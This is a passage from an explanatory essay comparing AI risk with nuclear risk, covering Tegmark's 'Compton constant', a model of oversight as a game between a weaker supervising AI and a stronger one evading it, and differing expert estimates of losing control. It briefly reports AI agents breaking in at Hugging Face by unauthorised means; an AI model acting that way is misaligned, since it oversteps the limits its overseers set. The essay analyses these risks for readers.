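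Deterrence also assumes that the danger comes from people who have something to lose. A bomb can't choose what to do, so deterring its owner is enough. In July 2026 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals of their own. The break-in at Hugging Face supports a more modest claim, that AI agents can choose unauthorised ways to pursue a goal that people have set.

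AI might also remove a safeguard that has existed with nuclear weapons, which is that the people operating them can disobey. Stanislav Petrov helped to prevent a nuclear war by breaking protocol when he judged a missile warning to be false. Patel worries that governments could replace people like him with AI systems that always obey. He would like AI to have a robust sense of morality, but recognises that behaviour one person considers virtuous may look to another like a loss of control, a problem that bombs don't raise because they don't make decisions.

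### A danger without a theory

Physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere because they had a theory of the reaction and so knew what to calculate. Nobody has a comparable theory for advanced AI. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which predict with reasonable accuracy how a model's performance will improve with more data and computing power, but not what the model will do with its abilities.

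The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. He put it at 90 per cent. He said it was not enough for companies to "feel good about it", and hoped that a figure agreed by several of them would create the political will for global safety rules.

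The constant takes its name from the doubtful odds that Arthur Compton supposedly gave Pearl Buck. Tegmark's paper, written with three students, does contain a model. It treats oversight as a game between a weaker AI that supervises and a stronger one that tries to get past it, and it rates the players much as chess players are rated. In chess, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

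1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. If D is 400, the result is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Researchers can measure such ratings in simple games between existing models. They cannot yet check whether the same pattern would hold for a superintelligence, or whether controlling one would resemble a game at all.

Estimates by other experts vary widely, partly because they describe different events. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That month Tegmark put the chance of people losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if companies raced to build superintelligent robots without restraint, according to CBS News' *Humans are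 "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. People could lose control without dying out, so the two men might disagree less than it appears from their numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no useful set of past cases and no precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

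They contrast this with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers knew the laws governing its motion and were unsure only of its exact path, so further observations could settle whether it would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor think research might also show whether catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, is a real possibility. Until then, they consider it a speculative risk.

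The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to safety arguments shows how little such a number may tell a doubtful reader. If a model gives a 90 per cent chance of losing control, and the reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that the model is sound, the reader's overall estimate is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × x

where x is the chance of losing control if the model is unsound. Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the estimate lies anywhere between 9 and 99 per cent. A model that gave a reassuringly low figure would be just as uninformative to that reader.

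Tegmark is still right to ask companies for their reasoning. A company that builds a more powerful system and says it will be safe is also judging the risk, and publishing its calculations would let outsiders find the weakest assumptions. Nobody yet knows what measurement would settle whether a superintelligence would be safe, whereas physicists knew after LA-602 what they still had to measure.
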